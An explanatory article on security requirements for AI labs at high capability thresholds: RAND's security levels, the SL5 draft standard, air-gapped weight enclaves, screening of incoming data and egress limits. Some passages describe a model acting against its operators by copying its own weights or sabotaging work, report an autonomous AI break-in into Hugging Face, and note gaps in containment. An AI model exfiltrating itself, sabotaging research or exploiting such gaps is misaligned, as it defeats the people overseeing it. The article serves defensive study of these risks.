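# Security requirements for AI labs at high capability thresholds: air gaps, data centres and model weights

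## Model weights, attackers and security levels

Security requirements at high capability thresholds are the protections an AI company commits to putting around a model once it can do something dangerous enough, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. They cover networks, buildings, chips and staff. Most began as voluntary promises by the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A few governments have started to turn some of them into law. The protections mainly guard the very large files that contain the model's weights.

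### What a thief would get

A language model converts text to numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to predict the next word. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time, over an enormous amount of text, until the predictions are good. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, is the standard account of why model weights need protection. Much of its case is that a thief avoids the cost of training a model and pays only to run it. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part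 of one. The thief also needs some computers and the model's architecture, meaning the plan of the calculation, which it may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. They fill terabytes, so copying them out is conspicuous, and most people who use a model at work never need to read the raw file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, points out that a valuable training technique may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation, and that it is held in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. A stolen weight file can be used immediately, whereas a stolen technique helps a rival build future models, provided the rival has the chips and the engineers. The two losses call for different defences, so a company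 could secure its weights very well and still lose its methods.

Most of a developer's safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy of a model's weights. Filters that screen requests, logs of what users do, and staff who close abusive accounts all operate on the developer's own systems. Training the model to refuse certain requests changes the weights themselves, so that safeguard is copied with them. However, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) observes that theft takes a model entirely out of its developer's control and lets an adversary remove the safety measures by fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the thief could then distribute the unrestricted version at scale. The developer has no way to recall it. RAND left openly published models out of its study for much the same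 reason, since there is no point in guarding a particular copy once anyone can download the weights.

### If the model can do this, protect it like that

A capability threshold is a way of deciding which models need strict security, since protecting every model that way would be very expensive and, for most, pointless. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and states what safeguards must be in place if a model has it. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish their own thresholds, under different names. Twelve companies published or updated documents of this kind in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries.

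In practice, doubt can be enough to trigger the rule. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. This caution seems right, because the tests are getting harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

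The "then" half of the rule also has a timing problem. A model can cross a threshold from one version to the next, but a hardened building or a new security feature in a chip takes years. A company that waits for the test result before it starts to build will have the dangerous model years before it has the protection.

In 2024, company frameworks said which sort of attacker a model should be safe from, but RAND noted that they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Two companies could therefore promise protection against the same sort of attacker and mean quite different things. RAND wrote its five security levels to give companies and governments a common measure of security.

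### RAND's five levels

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by a class of attacker. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can probably hold off the third class and all weaker ones. RAND's team described each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint those descriptions unchanged.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation |
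|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who aim at everyone at once | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less money and much more access |
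| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 has more to do with how highly a state prioritises a target than with how powerful the state is. RAND's team estimated that the top states can each mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year. A company therefore needs roughly SL4 if it is one of many targets for such a state, and SL5 if it is a top priority.

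To decide which protections belong at which security level, the team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine groups ranging from software flaws to bribery to armed break-ins, and scored how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They then assigned each protection to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes realistic. They judged eight of the 38 attacks feasible for states but probably infeasible for anyone less capable. A company that follows ordinary corporate security practice could overlook all eight.

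The levels are cumulative. SL2 is good corporate practice, done thoroughly. It does not address insiders, although RAND's team considered them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 restricts insiders by letting fewer people reach the weights and making those who do go through software that makes copying hard. It also requires two independent layers of security in case one fails. SL4 requires four layers, and the critical protections must be in hardware because RAND's team would no longer rely on software assurances against a state. SL5 requires eight layers. Weights that are not being used to serve customers are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, under rules that should prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

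RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the other four. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024, RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Its team did not think that anyone could use off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. AI companies sell access to their models over the internet, so they could not disconnect these systems without cutting off customers. RAND's team thought that reaching SL5 would take new hardware, more research and probably help from national security agencies.

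The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously obstruct a state's top-priority operation. SL5 would be a waste of money if the first group is right, because SL3 would be enough, and also if the second is right, because SL5 would not stop such an operation either. RAND's levels are a compromise between these views. RAND also says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Nobody certifies companies at SL3, so a statement that a company "is at SL3" is somebody's judgment.

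### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to specify what the top security level would require. Thiergart, Tzfati and four colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project that started in March 2025 inside the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The Task Force brought together security engineers from the leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but state that being named does not imply endorsement.

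The Task Force wants companies to have the option of moving to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, rather than to move now. They should then be able to make the move within six months of deciding to. This goal is a response to the timing problem with thresholds, because companies can build the slow things early and decide later. Version 0.1 of the draft therefore concentrates on requirements with long lead times, such as buildings, hardware purchases and the organisation a company needs to run them. Meeting these requirements alone would not bring a company to SL5, which Thiergart and colleagues say also needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security rulebooks.

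The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. An overlay lists only differences from the catalogue, so the draft includes only the controls that are new or stricter under SL5. It uses this format because high-security organisations commonly use the catalogue already and can see at once what would change. It is a poor introduction for anyone else, since much of the content is in the catalogue.

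Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker in the bottom row of RAND's table, equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and can draw on a state's infrastructure. In 2024, RAND dealt with the theft, copying or imitation of weights, but Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the text that comes out of it (which an attacker could use to train an imitation). They count sabotage and disruption as harms alongside theft.

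Their intended customer is a company close to automating AI research. Such a company, they argue, would earn a growing share of its money from using the model in-house rather than selling access to it. If so, the conflict that troubled RAND's team becomes milder, because a model that serves no outside customers can run on a network with no outside connection. Without that isolation, keeping a model in-house offers little protection. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* judges that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder, but that difference would do little to stop a billion-dollar operation. The SL5 Task Force's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, on the default path, the industry will probably automate AI research before it does.

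### Outsiders, insiders and the model itself

A company with a dangerous model has to guard against outside thieves, its own people and the model itself. A protection that works against one may do little against another.

An outside thief has to get in, reach the weights and then move terabytes out, and can be stopped at any of these stages. An insider is already in and may already have access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about a great deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. Defending against insiders also helps against some outsiders, because a hacker who has taken over an employee's account shows up in the company's systems as that employee.

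The remaining danger is a model that acts against its operators, by trying to copy its own weights elsewhere or by sabotaging the work it is doing. A few years ago this danger was mostly theoretical. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DW reported that Hugging Face described the attack as the work of an autonomous agent system from end to end. OpenAI said one of the models involved was a more capable one it had not yet released.

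Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from its developer's, as a special kind of insider. They expect the defences against states to cover much of the problem. This is convincing for measures such as a physical cap on how much data can leave a room, which works the same way whoever is sending the data. But a model can't be screened with a background check or deterred by the threat of prison. They acknowledge that version 0.1 of their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, and say only that future revisions will probably address the threat more directly. RAND's 2024 scale focuses on theft and was not designed to cover misaligned models either. A high security level is therefore weak evidence that a company could contain its own model.

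### Has anyone stolen the weights of a leading model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they described security across the industry as uneven. RAND's 2024 report says that developers had already permanently lost control of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. RAND calls these leaks, which may be why Bengio and colleagues do not count them as thefts.

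No confirmed theft appears to have come to light since, up to early December 2026. The closest case was in September, when researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did it as a security test, and the reported access was to private code, not model weights (International Business Times, *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI*, 2026). Still, three people at a small firm are far from the bottom row of RAND's table. The break-in also raises a doubt about the table, which classifies attackers by number of people and by budget at 2024 rates. If an AI model can do part of the work, a small team may now belong a row or two lower than its headcount would place it.

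The absence of a publicly known theft is decent evidence that no criminal has put a leading model up for sale, but poor evidence that no intelligence service has stolen one, because a service would have good reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intrusions also often go on for years before the victim notices.

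Reports of "stolen" AI often concern distillation rather than theft of the weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes American companies' warnings about such attacks in September 2026. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because the result imitates the original. But the weights stay where they are, and isolating them doesn't prevent distillation because the model's answers go to paying customers by design.

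The latest public evidence on how well OpenAI and Anthropic would withstand a real attack is second-hand. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter, that both companies are at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of that report, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied their security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. That would leave them roughly able to resist organised criminals but vulnerable to a capable state.

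Anthropic disputed the account, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. Outside estimates of a company's security deserve some suspicion, but the two sides largely agree on the central point. As Faisal notes, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put sophisticated insiders, and states using novel chains of unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its current safeguards. The report added that no leading developer, including Anthropic, could defend against these attackers.

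## Air-gapped networks for building and running models

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. Armies and intelligence agencies have long used air gaps to protect classified computers. RAND's top security level and the SL5 draft standard both rely on them to protect the most sensitive model weights, because a remote attacker cannot log in to a machine with no outside connection. Air gaps are difficult for AI companies because their researchers download software and training data from the internet, and their customers use the models over it.

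### Air gaps and firewalls

USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020) gives the US government's definition of an air gap, which comes from its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Two systems have an air gap between them if they are not physically connected and data crosses "only manually, under human control", for example when someone copies a file to a drive, carries it over and plugs it in.

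Most companies use a firewall instead of an air gap. A firewall filters traffic between a company's network and the internet according to a list of rules, but the two stay connected. An attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall or a carelessly written rule can get in and out. RAND's 2024 report gives the example of the American bank Capital One, where a misconfigured firewall exposed the bank account information of 80,000 customers in 2019. An air gap has no such rules to get wrong, though people can still connect something by mistake.

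On RAND's scale, isolation first appears at SL3, as one of several options for engineers who need to work on the weights directly. They may run any code if the computer has no network connection, its USB ports and Bluetooth are off, and guards ensure that no electronic storage enters or leaves the room. RAND would limit this access to 50 people. It hardly matters what the code does as long as nobody can carry out much of a terabyte file in their head or on paper.

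The SL5 Task Force's draft proposes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which researchers have the least freedom to run code in the most isolated part of the network.

### A network inside a network

The outer layer of the Task Force's design is the SL5 network, where a company develops, trains and runs its protected models. It has no connection to outside networks and contains nothing the public can reach. Inside it, smaller networks called weight enclaves hold the weights and the machines that need to read them.

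Only a few kinds of work need to read the weights, including training, fine-tuning, inference (running a finished model) and mechanistic interpretability (studying the calculations inside a model). Systems that don't need the weights stay outside the enclave, as do less dangerous models.

| | Outer SL5 network | Weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the internet | None | None |
| Other links | Encrypted lines between sites | A controlled link to the outer network, with a cap on outgoing data |
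| Typical work | Writing code, prototyping, trying ideas on lower-risk models | Training, running, fine-tuning and examining protected models |
| Code that may run | Unreviewed code in confined environments, approved software elsewhere | Tested and signed code only |
| Location | One site or several | A single site |

A researcher on the outer network can use a protected model without handling its weights. Her computer sends a question into the enclave and receives the model's answer. The Task Force calls the enclaves air-gapped, and they are air-gapped from the internet. Under the government's definition, however, they are not air-gapped from the outer network, because questions and answers pass between the two automatically. The cap on outgoing data and strict control over which programs run inside the enclave protect the weights at that inner boundary.

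That control matters because a program with direct access to the weights could copy them. An enclave therefore blocks all software except approved programs. To be approved, a program must pass tests designed with state attackers in mind, and the company then signs it cryptographically. The signature is a number calculated from the program's exact contents and a secret key. The enclave's machines check it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the program since it was signed.

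A valid signature shows that this is the program the company approved. Whether the company was right to approve it depends on the testing. Testing is the harder part, because testers have to consider what a program could reveal over thousands of runs as well as in one. The Task Force also bans interactive coding in enclaves, meaning live sessions in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types another. Each command would be new, untested code.

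These requirements are stricter than those for RAND's isolated room because an enclave, unlike the room, has a working data link. The expected attacker is also stronger, a state that may already have recruited an employee or tampered with a component.

The outer network has looser rules, mainly to allow automated AI research. The Task Force expects protected models to write and run experiments, and people could not review all that code without delaying the work. The experiments can therefore run without full human review in confined environments with few privileges, which are either separate machines or virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer). A malicious experiment would be running on a network with no internet connection and no direct access to the weights.

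The outer air gap also protects training techniques, which the enclave cannot. A new technique may fit on a page, so a cap that stops terabytes of weights would let it through, and the researchers who work on it are already on the outer network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a similar design to protect techniques rather than weights. They call for air-gapped production systems at their fourth level, and at their fifth they would keep the most valuable techniques in completely isolated environments.

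### Two locks on every line between sites

The outer network can span several sites. Traffic between facilities must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so anyone tapping the line has to break both layers. At the far end, another pair of devices removes the layers in reverse order.

Using different suppliers matters more than the number of devices. If both devices came from the same manufacturer, a single programming error or deliberately planted weakness could compromise both. RAND's report gives an example of a planted weakness in the export version of TETRA, a radio encryption standard that police forces use around the world. It had contained a backdoor since 1995, but the public learned of it only in 2023.

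The US National Security Agency (NSA) already uses the same principle for government secrets. Its *CSfC Customer Handbook*, a guide to protecting classified data with commercial products, describes linking sites through two nested, independent encryption tunnels. NSA explains in a separate document on the programme that this is meant to stop an attacker from using a flaw in a single implementation to break into both tunnels.

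The Task Force asks for encryption devices certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a demanding US civilian standard. Government agencies and their contractors can get stronger devices that the NSA certifies, and the draft leaves open whether the civilian grade is enough against a top-tier state. A secure encryption device should also block all traffic when it breaks, so with two in series, the failure of either one can take down the link. The Task Force still has to work out how to provide spares without creating a way around the encryption.

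A long encrypted line provides weaker separation than a true air gap, because it may cross land the company does not control and its security depends on the encryption. The Task Force is stricter about the weights, requiring that each enclave fit inside one facility and that no network directly connect two enclaves. To move a full set of weights between enclaves, staff must transport it on encrypted drives under guard.

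### How outside data gets in

A company that let nothing in would soon have outdated software and no new training data, so the draft includes a procedure for incoming data. A batch of scientific papers intended for training would go through it like this.

The papers arrive in a staging area, a set of machines physically separate from the internal systems. Software there screens each one for content designed to attack a model or the data centre, including poisoned training examples, which teach a model bad behaviour, and jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model break its safety rules. It screens images, audio, video and computer code the same way, whatever the company plans to do with them, because a model might read any of them. Training data and the code that runs the data centre must meet stricter thresholds than less risky material.

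A paper that passes the software's screening can enter the internal network, while one that fails goes into quarantine, where a human reviewer clears or rejects it. Reviewers also handle files that the software could not process or classify with confidence. If the quarantine holds too much to read, they may check a sample large enough to test whether the detectors work. The company keeps examples of hostile files for study and records which version of the detector checked which data, so that it can screen old files again when the detectors improve.

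The draft's rule on incoming data requires that nothing can bypass the screening, but it does not specify how an approved file then enters the network. If a machine forwards whatever passes, the transfer is automatic and does not meet the government's definition of an air gap. Having someone carry the data across on a drive would meet the definition, but that person could not check a whole training set by reading it. One option in NIST's catalogue of controls is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, which would at least prevent anything from leaving by the same route.

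A more serious weakness is that reviewers see only what the software flags or cannot handle, so a hostile file it misses enters the network without human review. The Task Force calls reliable detection of such content an open research problem and considers the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers, the kind SL5 is meant to stop. Stricter screening would help only up to a point, because even rare false alarms add up quickly. A detector that wrongly flagged one document in 10,000 would quarantine 100,000 harmless ones for every billion it screened.

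Isolation protects much better against theft than against sabotage. To steal the weights, an attacker who gets a hostile file past the screening still has to move terabytes out of an enclave and then out of a network with no outside connection. Sabotaging the company's work doesn't require getting anything out. A poisoned file could, for example, lead a model inside the network to write subtly flawed security software. Sabotage becomes more dangerous as companies give models more of their research and security work.

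NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres mentions "sometimes physical air-gapping" as a way to keep training sets untainted, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. An air gap makes it harder to tamper with data after it arrives, but doesn't help if the data was poisoned beforehand.

### One researcher's day

In *Security*, an undated talk about data centres and model weights, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops. A researcher with a protected model's weights on her laptop could try out an idea for fine-tuning the model at home.

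Under the draft, she has to work on site, because every computer on the protected network is inside a hardened area. Wireless devices are banned there, so her phone stays outside. Her computer is wired to the network and has no camera or microphone, so she can't video-call a colleague at another site. She also can't search the web or use a coding assistant that runs on another company's servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban such assistants for sensitive work from their fourth level upwards. But losing the assistant may not hinder her much, because she can ask the protected model, which is probably better at coding than any model on sale to the public.

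In the morning, a researcher writes code and tries it on a small, lower-risk model in a confined environment. Nobody has to review it first, so this goes about as fast as it would anywhere. Then she needs a piece of open-source software that the network doesn't have. Normally she would download it in seconds, but here someone has to bring it into the staging area and put it through screening. If the detector's result is unclear, she waits for a reviewer.

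By the afternoon the method works on the small model, and she wants to try it on the protected one. Her code must be tested and signed before it can enter the enclave. When it runs, it crashes after ten minutes. She can't open a live session to find out why, so she reads the error log, guesses at the cause and submits a new version for testing. The draft sets no time limit for approval. If each approval took a day, a bug that needed five attempts would take her a working week to fix.

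The delays would be worse for interpretability researchers, since much of their work involves looking inside a model, noticing something odd and following it up at once. RAND observed in 2024 that popular interpretability and debugging software gives users full access to the weights, and that working this way did not meet even its SL3 rules. A company could reduce the delays by approving a set of general-purpose tools in advance and letting researchers change only the settings. But more flexible tools make it harder for testers to foresee everything someone could do with them.

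When the experiment succeeds, she gets summary figures, but the cap keeps most of the raw output in the enclave. Her colleague at the other site can receive the figures over the encrypted line. If he needs the fine-tuned model, someone has to bring it to him on a drive.

### What an air gap stops

The best argument for putting up with all this is that few attackers have been able to cross an air gap. RAND cites research by the security company ESET, which identified 17 families of malware that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. The true number is probably higher, since many of these programs ran for years before anyone found them. ESET suspected state involvement in all 17 cases. RAND presents these cases as evidence that air gaps can fail, which they are, but they also suggest that an air gap shuts out most criminals and forces a state to get a person or a device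 into the building, where guards and searches might catch either.

Many classified networks run automatic tests to check that they are cut off from the internet. One expert told RAND's team that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. This is one person's estimate, and the report does not make clear whether it is the total or the figure for each network. Even as a total, it would mean that organisations with decades of practice accidentally break their own air gaps nearly every day. An AI company new to this should expect to do worse, at least at first, and would need to keep testing its isolation for as long as the network exists.

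Accidental connections are especially likely in an emergency. When an important system is down, an engineer may be tempted to plug in an outside device to diagnose the fault, and RAND warns that a capable attacker could exploit this. At their top level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to the strict rules, even during a breakdown. This removes that opportunity, but some breakdowns will last longer, leaving a very expensive data centre idle.

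### What it costs

Isolation makes it harder to keep software up to date. From SL3 upwards, RAND expects companies to install critical security updates on production systems within seven days. On an isolated network, each update first has to go through staging and screening, and any update for an enclave also needs testing and a signature. These steps leave known flaws open for longer, but a company that rushes them may let in a tampered update. The delay is less dangerous than on an ordinary network because outsiders cannot easily reach the flaws, but isolation offers little protection against an insider or a model already running on the network.

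Remote work largely disappears at the higher security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow it only from approved, fixed locations at their fourth level and ban it at the fifth for anyone working on the protected techniques. They also list on-site living quarters among the measures at the fifth level. Some researchers would refuse to work this way, and those with the most valuable knowledge can most easily find a job elsewhere.

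The commercial cost could be even larger, because a company can't sell access to a model on the SL5 network. That matters less to the Task Force's intended customer, which would increasingly use its best model in-house and could still serve the public with weaker ones from ordinary data centres. But a company that wants to sell its best model has to put a copy of the weights somewhere less secure, and a thief would go after that copy, so the air gap is practical only for models that a company is willing to keep off the market.

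A company that accepts these burdens alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, makes this argument for government involvement in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He argues that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of the most capable AI systems while defending them against a state's top-priority operations. Keeping one disconnected computer in a locked room is easy, but nobody has yet shown that thousands of researchers and AI agents can do competitive work under such conditions.

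The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they were split on whether the protection justifies the expense. More argument is unlikely to settle this. A trial would help, because it could show how much the security measures slow the work.

Nevo proposes small government-backed pilot facilities that would run finished models but not pretrain new ones. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so leaving it out makes the facility much easier to build. The pilots could also provide emergency protection for a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. This would be useful, but the model would have spent its whole training on a less secure network, and moving it would not recover a copy that someone had already stolen.

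The Task Force's main reply to the productivity objection is the looser outer network. Researchers spend much of their day writing code and testing ideas on smaller models, and the draft leaves most of that work unchanged. It also suggests ways to make better use of the narrow link from the enclave. For example, a protected model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models on the outer network could carry it out. This division of labour is sensible and should make the design tolerable for many teams, but it does little for people who need to work on the weights themselves. The approach also relies on confined environments to hold code written by very capable models, and environments meant to do that failed in several tests in 2026.

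The design is still under discussion. Lisa Thiergart presented the draft as a new overlay at a workshop on AI data-centre security in July 2026, according to NIST's programme (2026). Earlier that day, Lowell Wofford of Amazon's cloud business gave a talk called "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?"

### Training across several sites

The Task Force has no ready solution for companies that want to train one model in several places at once. In a common method of training large models, groups of chips work on different pieces of data, and each group calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine these changes before the next step, which may come only seconds later. A full set of changes contains roughly one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model.

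Within one building, fast cables carry this traffic. Between two sites, it would have to pass from one enclave to another, and the draft forbids a direct network link between enclaves. It could not go through the outer network either, because the cap on outgoing data is meant to stop anything as large as the weights from leaving. RAND's example of a cap, at SL3, was 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, at which rate a single full exchange of corrections would take a century. Moving the data on encrypted drives would also be too slow, because each exchange is due within seconds of the last.

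Engineers could ease the problem by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often. But a link fast enough to carry updates for the whole model during training could probably also carry the weights out in a reasonable time. A company would have to train a protected model entirely in one facility, or allow a much faster link between enclaves and find another way to guard that link. The Task Force lists training across distant sites among its key open questions.

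## Limits on how fast data can leave

Model weights fill terabytes, so copying them takes time. A company can slow the copying further by capping the speed of its outgoing connections. Security engineers call this cap an egress limit, where "egress" means outgoing data.

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for upload limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Greenblatt pointed out that model weights are much larger than source code or the emails of dissidents. A company might therefore be able to limit uploads from the servers that run its model so tightly that an attacker with complete control of those servers still could not get the weights out. Greenblatt added that upload limits are relatively simple to enforce.

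### The arithmetic

The time it takes to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

copying time in seconds = size of the weights in bits ÷ outgoing bandwidth in bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters (weights) at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, which a fast data-centre link can carry, and 93 days at 1 megabit per second, the speed of a slow home connection 20 years ago. The table also includes a five-terabyte model because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's weights as "multi-terabyte".

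| Outgoing bandwidth | One-terabyte model | Five-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 15 months |

These times assume that the thief has the whole connection to himself. Sharing it with legitimate traffic would slow him down.

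Most security measures work only against particular kinds of attack, but a cap on how much data can leave a data centre limits theft whatever method the attacker uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

### What the delay buys

No security team can respond to a theft that takes 80 seconds. If copying the weights takes 93 days, the team has three months to notice and cut the connection. A thief cut off after ten days would have about a tenth of the weights, too little for a working model.

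A cap also makes other defences more useful. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a forum post, Roy Rinberg explains that good monitoring forces a thief to trade speed against stealth, because the more data he takes, the more likely someone is to notice. Monitoring fails if he can take the whole model before anyone responds, which the cap is meant to prevent.

The delay needed depends on how quickly the company notices intruders. RAND's experts said that state intrusions often go on for years before the victim finds them, so 93 days might not be enough against a state. But an intruder who copies data around the clock for three months should be easier to spot than one who quietly reads files. RAND's example of a cap, 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, would give the company much more time to notice. For the one-terabyte model, that cap averages about 2,500 bits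 per second, roughly the speed of a home modem in the mid-1980s.

A long delay also reduces the commercial value of stolen weights. A competitor who takes two years to assemble them has a two-year-old model, which is not worth much in this industry. Delay does not make dangerous abilities obsolete in the same way, because a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon today will still be able to do so in two years.

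### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 Security Standard. These limits restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), egress limits were among more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others followed practices that security-conscious companies already used, but Anthropic described egress limits as more unusual and experimental.

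Anthropic called these controls "preliminary". It expected that the limits would, over time, become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of the company's systems. In its announcement, Anthropic said that introducing the controls had already helped it to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to understand what data was leaving its systems. It also saw the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary for weights.

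In February 2026 Anthropic claimed only that the limits made moving the weights out slower and easier to detect, which is much less than the 2025 goal. It repeated the description in April, in a report on whether Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, might itself act against the company. Anthropic thought its weight security would make some of those actions harder, though it had not designed the measures for that purpose.

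Egress limits were still among the ten controls Anthropic listed in August, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version of Anthropic's report leaves out the company's caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify the six.

Anthropic published no figure for the cap in either May 2025 or February 2026. It has a reasonable motive for secrecy, since the number could help an attacker plan. But without the number, outsiders can't tell whether copying the weights would take hours or months, which is most of what they need to know to judge the cap.

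### A cap in hardware

The SL5 draft standard requires a physical cap on how fast data can leave each weight enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every other protection fails and nobody detects an attempt to steal the weights. Training data can still enter at full speed. This suits training, which takes in a lot of data but needs to send out very little.

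Under the draft, each company chooses its own cap based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that theft is "infeasible within acceptable time scales". The draft does not define "acceptable", and an appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question. The underlying NIST control also requires tests of whether data can get out, but the draft lets each company decide how often to run them.

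Leaving the speed cap unspecified makes sense in a first version, because a cap that suits a five-terabyte model would be too loose for a much smaller one. But two companies could both claim to follow the draft even if one's cap was a thousand times higher than the other's. A later version could set a minimum time for copying a model's weights instead of a maximum speed, and each company could work out the speed for its own models.

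This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require alternative controls where it isn't true, though they don't say which. To keep outgoing traffic small, they suggest putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, combining results before sending them, or removing the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Safety monitors often read that reasoning to check what a model is doing, so if it is removed, they would have to run inside the enclave too.

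### Why a public product is harder to cap

A company can't set the cap below what its customers need to receive. Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces one terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about one terabyte. A cap just high enough for customers would therefore let the weights out in about a day. A commenter on the post put both figures at between one and ten terabytes, counting the text separately for each data centre. With those figures, getting the weights out could take anywhere from a few hours to ten days.

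The estimate is a worst case. Another commenter pointed out, and Rinberg agreed, that a thief who used the entire allowance for a day would leave no room for customers, and someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Still, customer traffic rises and falls, so the cap has to leave some room for busy periods. For a public product, the cap alone would delay a thief by hours or days, so the company depends heavily on its monitoring.

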